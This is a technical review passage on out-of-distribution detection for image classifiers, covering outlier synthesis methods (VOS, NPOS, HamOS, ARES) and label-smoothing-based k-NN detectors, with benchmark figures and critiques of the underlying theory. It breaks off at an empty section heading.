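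The final concern is artefacts, traces of the generating process that reveal an image as generated regardless of its content. Stable Diffusion produces large images, but a CIFAR-100 classifier takes images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the outliers must be shrunk. Doorenbos and colleagues compared two standard resizing methods. With Dream-OOD's encoder and the sampling method of NPOS, switching from one to the other cut the average FPR95 from 48.8% to 33.5%, although the outliers showed the same kinds of things. Choosing between the two at random during training later cut the FPR95 of NCIS from 18.6% to 12.8%. Resizing accounted for 21 of the 36 percentage points between the worst and best versions in that experiment.

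They conclude that the detectors respond more to low-level image statistics than to what an image shows. A direct test would be to generate ordinary ID images with the same model and resizing, and see whether the detector rejects them. Du and colleagues already make such images by taking embeddings from the middle of a class instead of its edge. Adding these images to the training data raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 87.3% to 88.5%, so the images evidently resemble their classes. If a detector still flags them as OOD, it has learned to recognise images made by Stable Diffusion.

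## Generating outliers among the embeddings

A classifier's last layer receives only the embedding of an image, so outliers can be sampled directly as embeddings during training. This requires no image generator and little computing time, since an embedding has a few hundred numbers and a photograph has many thousands. But people can't see what an embedding represents by looking at it, so it is harder to tell whether a real input could produce anything like the sampled outliers.

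### How VOS works

VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, is the method of Du and colleagues. It treats the embeddings of each class as a Gaussian cloud and trains the network on points from the edge of that cloud. They designed it for object detection, where each object in a picture has its own embedding, but it works the same way for whole images. Each training step has four parts:

1. The embeddings of the current batch enter a queue for their class, and the oldest ones leave it. A queue holds up to 1,000 embeddings.
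2. VOS computes the mean $\mu_k$ of each queue and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share, as the Mahalanobis score does.
3. For each class, it draws 10,000 points from the Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma)$ and keeps only the one with the lowest density. This point is the virtual outlier $v$.
4. The last layer converts $v$ into logits, and these give its energy $E(v)$. A small network $\phi$ turns the energy into $s$, the estimated probability that an input is ID.

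The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{\phi(E)}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss for the task, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}$ is the logistic loss on the energy that Dream-OOD later used too. In object detection, the energy also has a learned weight for each class, because some classes are much more common than others. At test time, $s$ serves as the score.

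Training introduces the outliers only at iteration 12,000 of 18,000, because the Gaussians fit poorly while the classes still overlap. Introducing them at iteration 2,000 lowered the AUROC from 83.4% to 78.6%. Setting the weight $\beta$ to 0.5 ruined the detector and also made it much worse at finding familiar objects.

Du and colleagues ran these trials on PASCAL-VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of labelled objects, and used copies of its validation images with added noise as the OOD data. This kept the real test sets out of the tuning. But the noisy copies still showed familiar objects, such as dogs, so the tuning partly favoured settings that made the network reject those objects in poor images.

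### Where the outliers lie

The least likely of 10,000 draws sounds like a point far from the rest, but in a space with many dimensions it isn't. Take a ResNet-34, whose embeddings have 512 dimensions, and measure the distance $r$ of a draw from its class mean in standard deviations:

$$r^2 = (v-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu_k)$$

The squared distance of a draw from the mean, measured in standard deviations, is a sum of 512 squared standard normal numbers, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with mean 512 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$. A typical draw therefore lies $\sqrt{512}$, or about 22.6, standard deviations from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 draws lies at about 25.3. Although the density is highest at the mean, almost no draws come closer than 20 standard deviations, because the region near the mean has so little volume.

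The virtual outliers thus form a thin shell around each class, only about 12% further out than ordinary members. Drawing more points barely moves the shell outward. A million draws would reach about 26 standard deviations, and reaching 30 would take roughly $10^{23}$ draws.

The shell is also far too large for the outliers to cover. In 512 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so two outliers of the same class are typically about 36 standard deviations apart, further than either is from the mean. If VOS keeps one outlier per class from each of the last 6,000 iterations, a new input whose embedding lies in a random direction from the class mean will be about 81 degrees away from the nearest outlier, so training can only work if the network generalises from a very sparse sample.

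The last layer makes the virtual outliers harder to distinguish from ordinary ID embeddings. Each logit depends on a single direction in the embedding space, and along any one direction a virtual outlier is only about 1.12 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 1 for an ordinary draw. With 20 classes, the energy depends on 20 of the 512 directions. Under the Gaussian model, the outliers should therefore have nearly the same energies as ordinary ID embeddings, at least before the network adapts to them.

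Two later methods use this geometry more deliberately. *VMF-GOS* (2026) scales all embeddings to length one and uses the chi-squared distribution to sample from a ring of low likelihood around each class. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* starts at the class mean and moves along directions in which the training embeddings vary little. It stops at a distance between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the distances for held-out ID embeddings. Its outliers are therefore displaced from the mean only along these low-variance directions, whereas the displacement of a VOS outlier is spread over all 512 dimensions.

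### What careful placement adds

VOS reduced FPR95 from 56.89% with the energy score alone to 47.53% when the ID data was PASCAL-VOC and the OOD data was photographs from COCO, another collection of everyday scenes. The network detected ID objects as accurately as before. On driving images, VOS had a smaller advantage over the best alternative, a contrastive method called CSI. VOS had an FPR95 of 44.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points over three runs, and CSI had 47.1%.

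Du and colleagues also replaced the virtual outliers with others. The table gives the AUROC on COCO for the same type of network.

| Outliers used in training | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Real photographs, with outlier exposure | 90.18 |
| VOS | 88.70 |
| Plain Gaussian noise as embeddings | 85.98 |
| None, energy score | 83.69 |
| GAN images | 83.67 |
| Image regions the detector takes for background | 77.26 |
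| ID embeddings with added noise | 68.02 |
| Blends of two ID objects | 63.99 |

VOS raises AUROC by 5.0 points over using no outliers. Plain noise, placed without regard to where the classes are, provides 2.3 of those points, and careful placement adds the other 2.7. That added gain is real but modest, since the AUROC of VOS had a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs. Du and colleagues think noise is too easy to separate from ID data to give a tight boundary.

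Badly placed outliers hurt detection much more than well-placed ones help it. Adding noise to ID embeddings produced outliers so close to the training data that the AUROC fell almost 16 points below the result with no outliers. Using real photographs as outliers gave an AUROC 1.5 points higher than VOS. However, the methods that used real photographs, GAN images and blends trained the network towards uniform predictions instead of using the energy loss, so comparing them with VOS does not isolate the effect of the outlier source.

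The GAN results also depended heavily on the network. On CIFAR-10, training with GAN outliers gave an AUROC of 89.60% on a WideResNet and 54.14% on a DenseNet, barely above chance. On the same two networks, VOS reached 94.06% and 95.33%, and MSP without outliers reached 90.90% and 92.46%, so training with GAN outliers made detection worse than using none.

One tuning experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that distance is what matters. Keeping the ten least likely draws per class instead of one raised FPR95 from 54.7% to 76.3%. But in the 512-dimensional example, the tenth least likely draw is about 24.8 standard deviations from the mean, only 2% closer than the first. FPR95 also went up and down for the numbers in between, falling from 69.7% with four outliers to 57.6% with five. Some of the difference is probably due to chance, and some may come from the number of outliers.

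### NPOS: no Gaussian for the class

In *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, Tao, Du and colleagues (2023) object that the embeddings of a class need not form a Gaussian cloud. If the cloud is curved or has several parts, its mean and covariance describe it badly, and points that are unlikely under the Gaussian may lie among real data. Their method, NPOS, uses nearest-neighbour distances instead, an approach Dream-OOD later borrowed for its second step.

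NPOS takes 200 to 300 edge embeddings per class, draws about 1,000 candidates around each using Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and keeps the candidate furthest from the data. This approximates rejection sampling, which draws points from the estimated density of the data and discards those where the density is above a threshold.

The method still uses a Gaussian, but it describes the noise around one embedding and not the shape of the class. Its geometry is the same as before, so in 512 dimensions the noise always has a length close to $22.6\sigma$. How far out the candidates land therefore depends largely on $\sigma$, and choosing among 1,000 of them changes the distance by only a few percent.

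NPOS also changes the classification loss. The new loss pulls each embedding towards a prototype, a reference vector for its class, so that classes become compact and their edges easier to find. To separate the effect of this loss from that of the new sampling, Tao and colleagues built VOS+, which uses the new loss but still samples from class Gaussians. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet-100 and got the following average FPR95.

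| Sampling | Ordinary cross-entropy | Prototype loss |
|---|---|---|
| Class Gaussians (VOS, VOS+) | 19.16% | 15.08% |
| Nearest neighbours (NPOS) | 17.94% | 5.76% |

Replacing the sampling helped a lot with the prototype loss but little with ordinary cross-entropy, so the Gaussian assumption seems to matter mainly once the embeddings are compact. In the same test, the energy score without any outliers had an FPR95 of 19.27%, and plain VOS barely improved on it.

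The advantage of NPOS shrank on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its FPR95 was 37.9%, compared with 41.3% for VOS+, and the AUROCs were practically equal at 91.22% and 91.19%. NPOS was better on plants and textures but worse on both scenery datasets.

When trained from scratch, NPOS had a clearer lead over plain VOS, with an average FPR95 of 10.2% against 27.9% on CIFAR-10 and 40.8% against 68.2% on CIFAR-100. But the CIFAR-100 average includes a large failure on photographs of places, where NPOS wrongly accepted 80.4% of the OOD images and VOS only 30.0%.

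The 5.76% figure is also favourable because it came from 1,000 candidates per edge embedding, the best of the five candidate counts that Tao and colleagues tried. FPR95 was 10.8% with 800 candidates and 8.7% with 1,200. Someone with no OOD data for choosing this setting should expect a result closer to these.

Nearest-neighbour sampling doesn't guarantee a real outlier either. *OVOR* (2024), which applies NPOS to classifiers that learn new classes in stages, notes that NPOS can generate points that lie among the training embeddings. Noise that moves a point away from one part of the data may move it into another.

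### HamOS: a path through the space between classes

NPOS keeps its outliers close to the edge of the data, where many of them may resemble one another. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) introduces HamOS, which is designed to produce more varied outliers. It moves a point through the space between two classes and collects outliers along the way.

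HamOS scales embeddings to length one, so they all lie on a sphere. For each class it takes the four nearest other classes and starts a path at the midpoint between each pair of class means. It then needs a measure of how far a point $z$ is from both classes $u$ and $v$, and uses the average of its two k-NN distances:

$$P(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_k(z, u) + d_k(z, v)\big), \qquad H(z,q) = -\log P(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|q\|^2$$

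Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the point as a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is $-\log P(z)$, so the ground is lower further from the two classes. The ball's momentum is $q$. In each round, the method gives the ball a random push, follows its motion for three short steps and usually accepts the new position, because the motion nearly conserves the ball's total energy $H$. The random pushes vary the ball's path, and the slope draws it away from the data.

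A path that leaves two classes could enter a third. HamOS therefore estimates the density of ID embeddings at each new position and rejects the move if the density is much higher than at the starting midpoint. Each path runs for five rounds and produces up to five outliers, some near the classes and some far away. Training pushes all of them away from the class prototypes.

Li and Zhang fine-tuned classifiers for 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, HamOS had an FPR95 of 10.5%, against 14.4% for NPOS and 42.4% for VOS. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 46.7%, 51.4% and 58.6%, in the same order. On ImageNet, HamOS again had the lowest FPR95, at 44.6%, but VOS (46.0%) did better than NPOS (50.4%). The classifier's accuracy on ImageNet was also higher after fine-tuning with HamOS (76.1%) than with NPOS (69.9%).

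Some of this comes from the training loss, which in HamOS includes the loss of CIDER, a method that makes classes compact and uses no outliers. CIDER alone had an FPR95 of 16.3% on CIFAR-10, 49.6% on CIFAR-100 and 46.3% on ImageNet. HamOS lowered these rates by about 6, 3 and 2 points, respectively. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, CIDER also did better than NPOS, which does use outliers.

Several related samplers also worked well in place of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and Li and Zhang conclude that the measure of distance from the classes matters most.

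### ARES: away from the edge

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, reject an aim that VOS and NPOS have in common. Outliers near the edge of the training data, they argue, are too much like the training data to stand for real OOD inputs. ARES tries to sample as far from the ID region as it can, in four stages:

1. **Escape.** It blends the training images with pictures of fractals, which are intricate computer-generated patterns, and keeps the original class labels.
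2. **Expansion.** It mixes the embeddings of pairs of blended images.
3. **Estimation.** It fits a single Gaussian to all the mixed embeddings, regardless of class, and keeps the least likely points.
4. **Divergence.** It trains the network to push apart the energies of the blended images and the outliers. The loss uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

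ARES had an average FPR95 of 8.6% on CIFAR-10 and 38.1% on CIFAR-100. The corresponding AUROCs were 98.1% and 91.2%.

Jung and colleagues removed the stages one at a time and tested the result on one set of scenes, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The complete method had an FPR95 of 6.0%. Without the fractals, the FPR95 was 11.3%, worse than the 8.4% of plain VOS in their main comparison. When they removed the Gaussian and chose outliers at random from the mixed embeddings, it was 6.75%. Picking the least likely points, the central idea of VOS, lowered the FPR95 by less than one percentage point in this test.

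Most of the gain came from the fractals, which also change what the classifier learns about familiar images. Earlier work had found that blending in fractals improves OOD detection. The main comparison in *ARES* does not include a classifier trained on the blended images without outliers, so the outliers' share of the gain is unknown. ARES was also trained for 500 epochs, while most of the competing methods were trained for 100. With 100 epochs, its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 13.5%, still below the 19.2% that Jung and colleagues measured for NPOS.

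The next table collects the average FPR95 from the three papers, for CIFAR-10 and then CIFAR-100, in percent.

| Figures from | VOS | NPOS | HamOS | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 27.9 / 68.2 | 10.2 / 40.8 | – | – |
| Li and Zhang | 42.4 / 58.6 | 14.4 / 51.4 | 10.5 / 46.7 | – |
| Jung and colleagues | 32.3 / 71.6 | 19.2 / 49.1 | – | 8.6 / 38.1 |

The papers use different networks, training schedules and OOD datasets. The result for NPOS on CIFAR-10 nearly doubles from the first row to the last, a larger difference than the one between NPOS and HamOS in the second row. NPOS beats VOS on CIFAR in all three papers, but the figures can't be used to rank HamOS against ARES.

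### Do real OOD inputs land near the sampled outliers?

All of these methods assume that the embedding of a real OOD input will be near the points they sample, or at least on the same side of the boundary learned from those points. This assumption may not hold. A network trained on cats may place dogs among the cats, as in the experiment described earlier, and a sampler that avoids the ID region will not put outliers there. Unfamiliar images can also produce weak activations, which may leave their embeddings inside the VOS shell. If the embedding layer ends in a ReLU, sampling from a Gaussian can produce negative values, which no image's embedding could contain.

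Jung and colleagues tested the assumption for VOS by comparing the energies of CIFAR-10 images, VOS outliers and real OOD images of house numbers. The energies of the VOS outliers overlapped mostly with those of the CIFAR-10 images and not with those of the house numbers, as expected from the argument about the last layer. The ARES outliers had energies closer to those of the house numbers. The test used one pair of datasets, and house numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 images, so it is weak evidence about OOD inputs that resemble the training classes. On such inputs, *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* found that VOS helped in some tests and did harm in another.

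Plots of the embedding space are weaker evidence because they reduce the embeddings to two dimensions. Du and colleagues show VOS outliers around the edge of a class, while Li and Zhang, as well as Jung and colleagues, show some of them inside the classes. However, when a shell in 512 dimensions is viewed along any two of its directions, a point 25.3 standard deviations from the center usually appears in the middle of the cloud.

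A user can start checking the assumption numerically without any OOD data. If the Gaussian model holds in 512 dimensions, about 95% of held-out ID embeddings should lie between 21.2 and 24.0 standard deviations from their class mean. If many lie beyond 25.3, the shell of outliers overlaps the ID data, and training on those outliers will teach the network to reject ID inputs. The check should use held-out images because the covariance matrix is fitted to the training embeddings.

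The second step requires some real outliers, which could be a few classes held back from training. The user trains a small classifier to tell the sampled outliers from ID embeddings, then applies it to the embeddings of the real outliers and of new ID images. An AUROC near 50% would mean that the sampled outliers do not help predict where the real ones lie. For a detector that relies on energy, the user can test the same thing by comparing the energies of the sampled outliers, real outliers and ID embeddings, as Jung and colleagues did.

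Even if both checks succeed, the careful sampling may add little. To test this, the same network can be trained with the same loss, but with plain Gaussian noise in place of the sampled outliers. Each version needs several runs, because the FPR95 of VOS on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 21 points across Li and Zhang's runs.

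## Label smoothing and nearest-neighbour distance

Label smoothing changes only the training targets, so it needs no outliers, real or artificial. It helps detect OOD inputs if it clusters the embeddings of familiar inputs so tightly that an unfamiliar input lies noticeably farther from the training data. Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) built a detector on this idea in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

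### Smoothed targets

The usual target for an image is a hard label, which gives probability 1 to the true class and 0 to every other class. Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of the probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes, including the true one:

$$y_k^{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the target, and this fixes the gap between the logit of the true class $y$ and the logit of any other class $j$:

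$$f_y - f_j = \log\frac{0.91}{0.01} \approx 4.51$$

With hard labels, widening the gap between the true logit and all the others always lowers the loss, which is 0.094 at a gap of 4.51 and 0.0004 at a gap of 10. With smoothed targets, the loss is lowest at a gap of 4.51, where it is 0.50, and rises to 0.90 at a gap of 10. The best gap depends on the number of classes. For the same $\alpha$, it is 2.9 with two classes and 9.1 with 1,000.

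Smoothing also affects how the network divides probability among the wrong classes, as Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) show in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*. Suppose the network gives the true class 0.91. With hard labels, the loss is 0.094 no matter how the remaining 0.09 is divided. With smoothed targets, the loss is 0.50 if the 0.09 is divided evenly, but 0.66 if one wrong class gets 0.082 and each of the others gets 0.001. The loss is therefore lowest only when all the wrong logits are equal.

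### Why the clusters tighten

Label smoothing began as a way to improve accuracy. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, examined what it does to the embeddings. They treat the last layer's weights for class $k$ as a template $w_k$ and expand the squared distance from an embedding $z$ to that template:

$$\|z-w_k\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,z^\top w_k + \|w_k\|^2$$

Ignoring the bias, the logit of class $k$ is $z^\top w_k$. The term $\|z\|^2$ is the same for every class, and the templates usually have about the same length, so a higher logit means a shorter distance to that class's template. A logit gap of 4.51 means that the squared distance to every wrong template exceeds the squared distance to the right one by about 9.0. Hard labels let one cat image lie fairly close to the dog template and another close to the truck template. Smoothed targets push both images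 towards a position equally far from all the wrong templates.

Müller and colleagues checked this by projecting embeddings onto the plane through three templates. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with hard labels, the airplanes, cars and birds formed broad clusters. With label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$, the clusters were much tighter and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. Accuracy was almost the same, 86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it, so the tighter clusters did not come from better classification.

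The argument from logits covers only part of the embedding space. With ten classes, the logit gaps fix an embedding's position along nine directions. In a 256-unit layer, the other 247 directions don't affect the gaps, but they do affect the distance between two embeddings. Whether the clusters also tighten in those directions has to be measured.

In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the average distance between embeddings of the same class in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Label smoothing reduced it from 0.311 to 0.263 on the training images and from 0.331 to 0.254 on the validation images. The validation result matters more for detection, because a detector in use sees only new inputs. Guo and colleagues measured the ratio of variation within classes to variation between class means on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a third image set. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this ratio fell faster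 during training and ended lower than with hard labels, and the class means were more evenly spaced. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) shows the same pattern on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images that Bahri and colleagues also use.

Zhou and colleagues propose a further cause of the tightening. They show that smoothing is equivalent to adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\alpha\Big(f_y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\Big)$$

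When the network is right, this penalty lowers the largest logit, but when it is wrong, the penalty lowers the logit of the true class and makes the mistake worse. They argue that this effect compresses the clusters. Their alternative, MaxSup, always penalises the largest logit, and it gave a within-class distance of 0.293 on training images. MaxSup still produced more than a third of the reduction that smoothing did, so the handling of mistakes is probably not the only cause of the compression.

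Label smoothing tightens clusters but discards information about how individual inputs resemble other classes. Müller and colleagues plotted embeddings of two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench. With hard labels, the embeddings showed how much a particular poodle resembled a tench, and smoothing erased nearly all of this information. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reused embeddings from ImageNet networks to tell car models apart. A linear classifier on those embeddings was right 60.3% of the time when the network had been trained with hard labels and 54.8% when it had been trained with smoothed ones. This is a concern for OOD detection too, because the discarded features may be the ones that would have separated an unfamiliar object from the familiar classes.

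### The Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis

From the observation about clusters, Bahri and colleagues hypothesise that label smoothing contracts the embeddings, and that examples of the same class move together faster than examples of different classes. They credit the idea to Müller and colleagues. For the detector, they restate it as the claim that ID embeddings contract towards the training data faster than OOD embeddings do.

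The restated claim does not follow from the original one, because tight clusters for the known classes do not determine where an unfamiliar input will land. In the earlier experiment, dogs landed among the cats, and smoothing might pull such inputs into the clusters along with the familiar ones.

The contraction must also differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs to improve detection. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every distance leaves it unchanged. Some of the contraction from smoothing is probably uniform in this way. Training with hard labels keeps increasing the logits, which tends to stretch the whole embedding space, and smoothed targets limit that stretching for both kinds of input.

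Bahri and colleagues tested the restated claim by plotting the distance from each test input to its nearest training embedding. They used a clothing classifier with handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) as the OOD data, and a house-number classifier with faces (CelebA). In both cases, label smoothing shortened the distances more for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, though it shortened both. This supports the claim for two pairs of datasets in which the ID and OOD images look nothing alike.

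### Computing the score

The detector measures distance with the k-NN radius, which is the radius of the smallest ball around a point that contains $k$ training points:

$$r_k(z; Z) = \inf\{\,r>0 : |Z \cap B(z,r)| \ge k\,\}$$

Here $Z$ is the set of training embeddings and $B(z,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $z$. With $k=1$, the radius is simply the distance to the nearest training embedding. The calculation ignores class labels and has three steps:

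1. For each of $M$ layers, compute the radius $r_k$ of the new input's activations among the training activations at that layer.
2. Divide it by $\hat{Q}_i$, the average radius of the training examples at layer $i$. Each training example's radius leaves out the example itself, since its distance to itself is zero.
3. Average the results over the layers, and flag the input as OOD if the average exceeds a threshold.

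If $g_i(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $i$, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{r_k\big(g_i(x);\,g_i(X_{\text{train}})\big)}{\hat{Q}_i}$$

Distances in one layer may be many times larger than in another, so the division puts the layers on a common scale. The following example uses made-up distances for two layers, A and B, with $k=1$. It assumes that smoothing reduces distances to a quarter of their original values for familiar inputs and to half for unfamiliar ones.

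| | Hard labels: A / B | Score | Smoothed: A / B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training average | 2.0 / 0.40 | – | 0.5 / 0.10 | – |
| Familiar input | 1.8 / 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.45 / 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar input | 6.0 / 0.50 | 2.13 | 3.0 / 0.25 | 4.25 |

With hard labels, the unfamiliar input is 6.0/2.0 = 3 times as far from the training data as usual in layer A and 1.25 times as far in layer B, so its score is the average, about 2.13. Smoothing doubles the unfamiliar input's score and leaves the familiar input's score at 1.00. If smoothing had cut all the distances to a quarter, dividing by the usual distance would have left every score unchanged.

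Setting the threshold on held-out ID images is safer than basing it on the training average. Müller and colleagues found that one class of CIFAR-100 images formed a very tight cluster in training, but its validation images spread towards the middle of the plot. Ordinary new inputs can therefore have scores well above 1.

### What the theory covers

Bahri and colleagues support the detector with a theorem about the k-NN radius and a proposition about smoothing. Theorem 1 treats the embeddings as draws from a smooth probability density in $d$ dimensions and defines an OOD point as one where the density is zero. Given enough neighbours and a suitable threshold, a detector that flags points with a radius above the threshold will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, catch every OOD point, and any ID point it flags (a false alarm) will lie where the density is low. The density at which false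 alarms can occur falls towards zero as the number of training examples $n$ grows and $k/n$ shrinks.

The difficulty is the number of neighbours that the theorem requires:

$$k \ge 256\,\big(\log(2/\delta)\big)^2\, d\,\log n$$

Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images. With $\delta = 0.05$, the squared logarithm is 13.6 and $\log n$ is 11.0, so $k$ must be at least about 38,000 times the dimension. In one dimension, that is almost two thirds of the training set. In two, it is about 77,000, more than the whole set. The hidden layers in the experiments have up to 256 units. The experiments use $k=1$, so the theorem does not apply to them.

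More data would help only slowly. A corollary gives a bound on the false-alarm rate that falls, at best, in proportion to $(k/n)^{1/(1+d)}$. For the ten-dimensional Fashion-MNIST logits, halving this bound takes about 2,000 times as many examples at the same $k$. The definition of OOD is also a limitation. The density is not zero where dogs land among the cat embeddings, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a large radius there.

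Proposition 1 concerns a convex ID region in which the density stays above some minimum. It models label smoothing as a map that pulls every ID point towards one centre and every OOD point towards the edge of the region, with a stronger pull on the ID points. The radius of an OOD point then grows relative to that of an ID point, provided that the OOD point lies at least a certain margin outside the region and $n$ is large enough.

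The proof shows that unequal contraction helps the detector, but it assumes the contraction and does not connect it to smoothed targets or network training. Theorem 1 and Proposition 1 also cannot describe the same data, because Theorem 1 needs a density that falls gradually to zero at the edge of the ID region, while Proposition 1 needs one that drops to zero abruptly.

The margin excludes the inputs for which improvement would matter most. In the table's example, distances shrink to a quarter for ID points and to a half for OOD points. The proof then needs the margin to be at least as large as the largest k-NN radius of any ID point. OOD points that far out already score at least as high as every ID point, so the detector gains nothing on them. The proposition can apply to OOD points that the detector would otherwise confuse with ID points only if OOD distances shrink by less than half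 the factor that ID distances do.

Convexity is also a poor fit, because a convex region contains the whole line between any two of its points. If cats and dogs form separate clusters, the region must include the empty space between them, and an unfamiliar animal whose embedding falls there counts as ID. The proposition therefore does not cover inputs between classes, although the k-NN radius could well detect them in practice. Pulling all ID points towards one centre also shrinks the distances between classes by the same factor as the distances within them, whereas the original hypothesis is that distances within classes shrink faster.

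### Results on small networks

The case for the method thus depends on the experiments. Bahri and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST, they used a plain network with three layers of 256 units, trained for 20 epochs. For SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CelebA, they used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, trained for 10 epochs. The CelebA classifier was trained only to detect whether a face was smiling.

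They set $\alpha = 0.1$ and $k = 1$ throughout and did not tune either setting on OOD data. They ran each test five times, and the median standard error was about 0.7 percentage points. The table gives the AUROC for some of the 31 pairs of datasets.

| Training data | OOD data | MSP (%) | k-NN, hard labels (%) | k-NN, smoothed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 69.7 | 96.9 | 99.7 |
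| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 67.3 | 96.2 | 98.9 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 82.1 | 72.2 | 85.5 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 78.5 | 85.7 | 90.6 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 63.8 | 60.5 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 63.3 | 57.3 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Omniglot | 35.6 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 72.5 | 38.4 | 38.1 |

Smoothing raised the AUROC of the k-NN score on 26 of the 31 pairs, and the average gain over all 31 was 4.2 points. The gain averaged 9.0 points for classifiers trained on SVHN and 5.5 for those trained on CelebA, but only 0.8 for those trained on CIFAR-10, which is about one standard error. When the SVHN classifier was tested with CIFAR-10 images as the OOD data, the k-NN score was 10 points worse than MSP without smoothing and 3 points better with it.

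For CIFAR-10 classifiers, distance to the training embeddings often failed to distinguish OOD inputs from new CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of similar objects, the smoothed k-NN score still did worse than MSP. On house numbers its AUROC was 38.1%, well below chance, so the house numbers tended to lie closer to the training embeddings than new CIFAR-10 images did. Perhaps plain, low-contrast images produce weak activations that fall in a crowded part of the embedding space. Smoothing didn't fix this problem. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 61.9%, but a user without OOD data wouldn't know to reverse it, and the reversed score would fail badly on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters.

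The reverse pairing worked far better, with the house-number classifier separating CIFAR-10 images at an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector's success on one pair of datasets is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work when their roles are swapped.

Several of the tests also treat inputs as OOD even though the classifier could have labelled them correctly. Ten of the 31 pairs use mirrored or upside-down copies of the ID images, so a mirrored shoe counts as OOD even when shoes are an ID class. One OOD set for the MNIST classifier consists of handwritten digits from another collection, EMNIST. The k-NN score separated these from MNIST with an AUROC of 96.6% without smoothing and 95.0% with it. This separation is a fault if the detector is meant to react only to new classes. Smoothing helped on 17 of the 21 pairs that don't use flipped images.

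The comparison with other detectors suggests that the method's performance comes partly from the k-NN radius itself. Bahri and colleagues applied a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the training data, to the same layers. The smoothed k-NN score beat it on all 31 pairs and beat MSP on 24. Another nearest-neighbour method, which checks whether the 50 nearest training examples share a label but ignores their distance, came closer. It lost on most pairs but won on five of the seven with the house-number classifier, including the one with CIFAR-10 (87.3% against 85.5%).

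### Neighbours, smoothing and layers

Bahri and colleagues varied $k$ on two pairs of datasets, with and without smoothing. A larger $k$ always gave a slightly lower AUROC, so they recommend $k=1$, which also makes the search faster. However, their theorem requires a large $k$, and later work on larger networks has used larger values. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) runs a well-known k-NN detector with $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100. With $k=1$, one mislabelled or unusual training image can make similar OOD inputs look familiar, while with a larger $k$ it takes a group of such images.

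The AUROC generally rose with $\alpha$ to a point and then fell. The best $\alpha$ differed among the four pairs tested, and finding it for a new task would require OOD data. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 gave reasonable results in most cases.

The choice of layer made a larger difference. The next table gives the AUROC of single layers for the CelebA classifier with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data.

| Layer | Hard labels (%) | Smoothed (%) |
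|---|---|---|
| Logits | 47.4 | 56.6 |
| One before the logits | 71.7 | 76.0 |
| Two before | 64.1 | 69.9 |
| Three before | 60.6 | 58.3 |
| Average of all four scores | 60.5 | 69.2 |

The layer just before the logits did best, beating the average of all four layers by 6.8 points. The same was true with CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as the OOD data. For Fashion-MNIST, averaging did no harm, because all three layers already had an AUROC above 97% after smoothing. Bahri and colleagues note that no single layer is always best, which is a reason to average when no OOD data are available for choosing one. These results suggest the layer before the logits is the safer default.

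Smoothing helped least in the layer furthest from the output, where it slightly lowered the AUROC for all four OOD datasets tested with the CelebA classifier. This may be because the choice of loss mainly affects later layers. Kornblith and colleagues compared ImageNet networks trained with nine losses, including label smoothing, and found consistent differences only in the last third of the layers. If smoothing hardly changes the early layers, averaging over many of them would dilute its effect. Bahri and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using only the fully connected layers at the end of LeNet-5.

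### Does contraction explain the gain?

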